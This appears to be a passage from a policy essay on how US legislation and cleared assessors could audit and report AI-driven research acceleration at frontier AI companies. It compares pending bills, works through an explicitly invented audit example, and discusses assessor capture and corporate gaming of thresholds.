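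Access is also of limited use if evaluators can't tell anyone what they find. METR saw Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration but could not publish most of the evidence behind it. A law on embedded evaluators would therefore need to specify what they may publish and which officials they may tell about the rest.

### What the bills would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, would require outside checks of the largest developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private verifiers that had shown their independence from the AI industry, and could revoke a license if, for example, a verifier's methods became obsolete.

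Verifiers would send their reports to the Under Secretary securely. The public would get developers' safety frameworks and a report on each new model. Developers could redact trade secrets and material that affects national security but would have to justify the redactions, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *HR9925*, a summary by the policy-tracking site PRIA.

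The bill would do little to collect acceleration data. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but the bill defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A company whose research was running at five times its normal speed might therefore have nothing to report.

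The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it. That could become a problem, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time. Anthropic acknowledges this in its proposals, according to The Decoder.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, an earlier draft by the same two lead sponsors, would have given CAISI a larger role. CAISI's director would have licensed the verifiers and received reports of serious incidents, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have written CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for three years, ten times its present budget, according to the news site ArcaMax. CAISI's authority would have ended three years after the law took effect, so Congress would have had to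 review CAISI's work or let that authority lapse.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a stricter approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. Their bill would require developers to take part in an Energy Department program, which includes classified testing, before releasing an advanced model. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. Within about a year, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The program would give officials much better evidence than a voluntary test, but it would also put several companies' most valuable secrets in one department.

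| Proposal | Who holds the data | Who checks the holder | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research centers as assessors | The NSA | The centers | Criteria for trusted partners |
| Auditing clearinghouse | The companies | Auditors whom the clearinghouse assigns | Which auditors are accredited |
| Embedded evaluators | The companies | The evaluators | Whatever the evaluators may publish |
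| FRONTIER Act | The companies, with reports to the Under Secretary | Licensed verifiers | Safety frameworks and redacted reports on models |
| Risk Evaluation Act | The companies and the Energy Department | Congress | Mostly what Congress or the department chooses to release |

None of these bills has become law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no sign of progress since. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

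The annual defense bill is an attractive place for such measures because Congress nearly always passes it. The fiscal year 2026 bill ordered the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. That report will cover the department's own plans for AI, so it may include little about research inside companies.

Congress was still working on the next defense bill in early December. Amodei's three requests for the bill all concern chips or chipmaking equipment, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It is unclear whether the final version will give CAISI or the NSA new testing duties.

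Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January. President Trump could veto a bill they passed, but not the subpoena to Anthropic that the journalist Kelsey Piper wants.

### A worked arrangement

Parts of these proposals could be combined into a system for acceleration data. In the example below, every number and date is invented.

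CAISI first publishes the method for measuring research speed, including which tasks count and how to treat time staff spend correcting AI mistakes. The method has to be public because engineers without clearances must follow it.

The company keeps its raw records in a secure enclave, an isolated computer system where approved people can run calculations but can't copy anything out. The records include experiment logs, timing trials and the instructions given to AI agents. Each month the company sends its assessors a hash of the records, a short string of characters that doesn't reveal their contents but would change if anyone altered a single entry, so the assessors can detect later changes.

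The assessors are cleared staff from a federally funded research center. They also check a random sample of the records against computing bills and interviews with researchers, because a hash can't show that the records were true to begin with. If 5 percent of the records were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one false record about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), though the assessors would still have to recognize it as false.

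Suppose in the first quarter of 2027 the company times 40 pairs of similar research tasks. Its researchers need 620 hours without AI and 200 hours with it, so the company reports a speed-up of 3.1. The assessors find that the company left out 48 hours researchers spent repairing AI-written code. They correct the figure to 620 / 248, or 2.5.

The assessors send the same classified report to the House and Senate intelligence committees and to the two committees that oversee CAISI, so none has to rely on another's account. The report gives the corrected figure, the margin of error, the reason for the correction and a comparison with other companies.

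The public sees only which of four bands a company is in: below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, or 8 and above. If the company moves into a higher band, CAISI publishes a notice within 30 days. The president can delay the notice once, for up to 60 days, but must tell the committees why. The delay would give officials time to respond to an alarming jump, such as one from 3 to 9, without letting them hide it indefinitely.

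The exact figure would become public two years after the quarter ends. Declassifying it would not be enough, because CAISI could still withhold it as confidential business information. The company would have to agree in advance that this protection ends on the same date, or Congress would have to require it by law. The company's research methods would stay confidential.

The table shows what each audience would see if the speed-up then rose sharply in the second quarter.

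| Audience | First quarter of 2027 | Second quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The company | All its records, and its own estimate of 3.1 | All its records, and its own estimate of 5.0 |
| Cleared assessors | The records in the enclave, and a corrected figure of 2.5 | The records in the enclave, and a corrected figure of 4.6 |
| Congressional committees | 2.5, with a likely range of 2.1 to 3.0 | 4.6, with a likely range of 3.8 to 5.6 |
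| The public, in 2027 | "From 2 to 4" | "From 4 to 8", with a notice that the company has probably crossed a threshold |
| The public, in 2029 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The notice includes the word "probably" because the likely range starts just below 4. CAISI would have to decide beforehand whether to use the central estimate or the bottom of the range to trigger a notice. If it used the bottom, a sufficiently imprecise measurement would allow the company to triple its measured speed without triggering one.

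Bands also hide important differences. A band labeled "below 2" would have concealed how close Anthropic's private estimate was to 2, just as the company's public report did. CAISI could partly solve this by adding "close to the next threshold" when the likely range includes that threshold.

The arrangement would keep the most valuable material, the company's research methods, out of government databases. The company's engineers could still read all its records, because the government would classify only the assessors' report.

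### Cost and delay

METR's investigation of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take 550 staff-weeks a year, or between 11 and 12 full-time people. If each cost $400,000 a year, including secure offices, the total would be about $4.6 million. That is nearly half of CAISI's budget but less than 5 percent of what the June draft would have authorized. It would be harder to find a dozen people who understand AI research, can get clearances and would turn down much higher salaries at AI companies.

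A company that is speeding up could also do a great deal in eleven weeks, which is nearly a quarter. The assessors could warn the committees as soon as the company's own figure crossed a threshold, then correct the figure later. In the example, the company's estimate of 5.0 would trigger a warning at once. But a company that underestimated its speed would still get a few more weeks before anyone noticed.

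### Measuring the wrong thing

The measurement method may be the hardest part to build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized an OpenAI policy proposal for specifying its measurement methods, thresholds and assessors in much less detail than its limits on state law. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. For example, a timing trial designed around human researchers would become almost meaningless if AI agents did nearly all the research.

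Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that licensed verifiers can update their methods without a new law. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, likes that verifiers would compete and could lose their licenses for poor work.

This is a good answer for safety audits but a weaker one for acceleration data, because figures from different methods can't be compared, as the wide range of METR's estimates for Anthropic showed. A better compromise would be for every assessor to calculate one common figure and add any other measures it found useful. When CAISI changed the common method, assessors could use both the old and new versions for a year so that readers could tell a real jump from one caused by the new method.

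### Capture

Assessors may come to serve the organizations they are supposed to check. Embedded evaluators depend on the company for access and work beside its staff every day. Staff at a research center may hope for a job at an AI company, and the government pays their salaries.

The companies are also helping to design the rules. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race. Rules that slowed everyone equally could help preserve its lead. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law, but not a reason to reject embedded evaluators, who would see Anthropic's secrets too.

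Congress could rotate assessors between companies every year, bar them for a few years from taking jobs at those companies, and have the GAO repeat a few of their checks. With rotation, though, each new team would have to learn how the company works, and more people would see each company's methods.

### Gaming the thresholds

A company that wanted to avoid a public notice might try to keep its figure at 3.9. It could choose trial tasks that AI does badly, move its most automated project to a subsidiary, or count an agent's work as a person's because someone had approved it.

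The assessors could choose the trial tasks themselves and set thresholds on several measures, such as the share of research computing that AI agents direct. The company would then have to distort all the measures consistently. The committees would also see the exact figures, and four quarters in a row at 3.9 would look suspicious.

Some companies might want to cross a threshold. A firm about to sell shares could welcome an official notice that its AI had made research four times as fast. The assessors therefore need to look for exaggeration as well as concealment, and in the example they found exaggeration.
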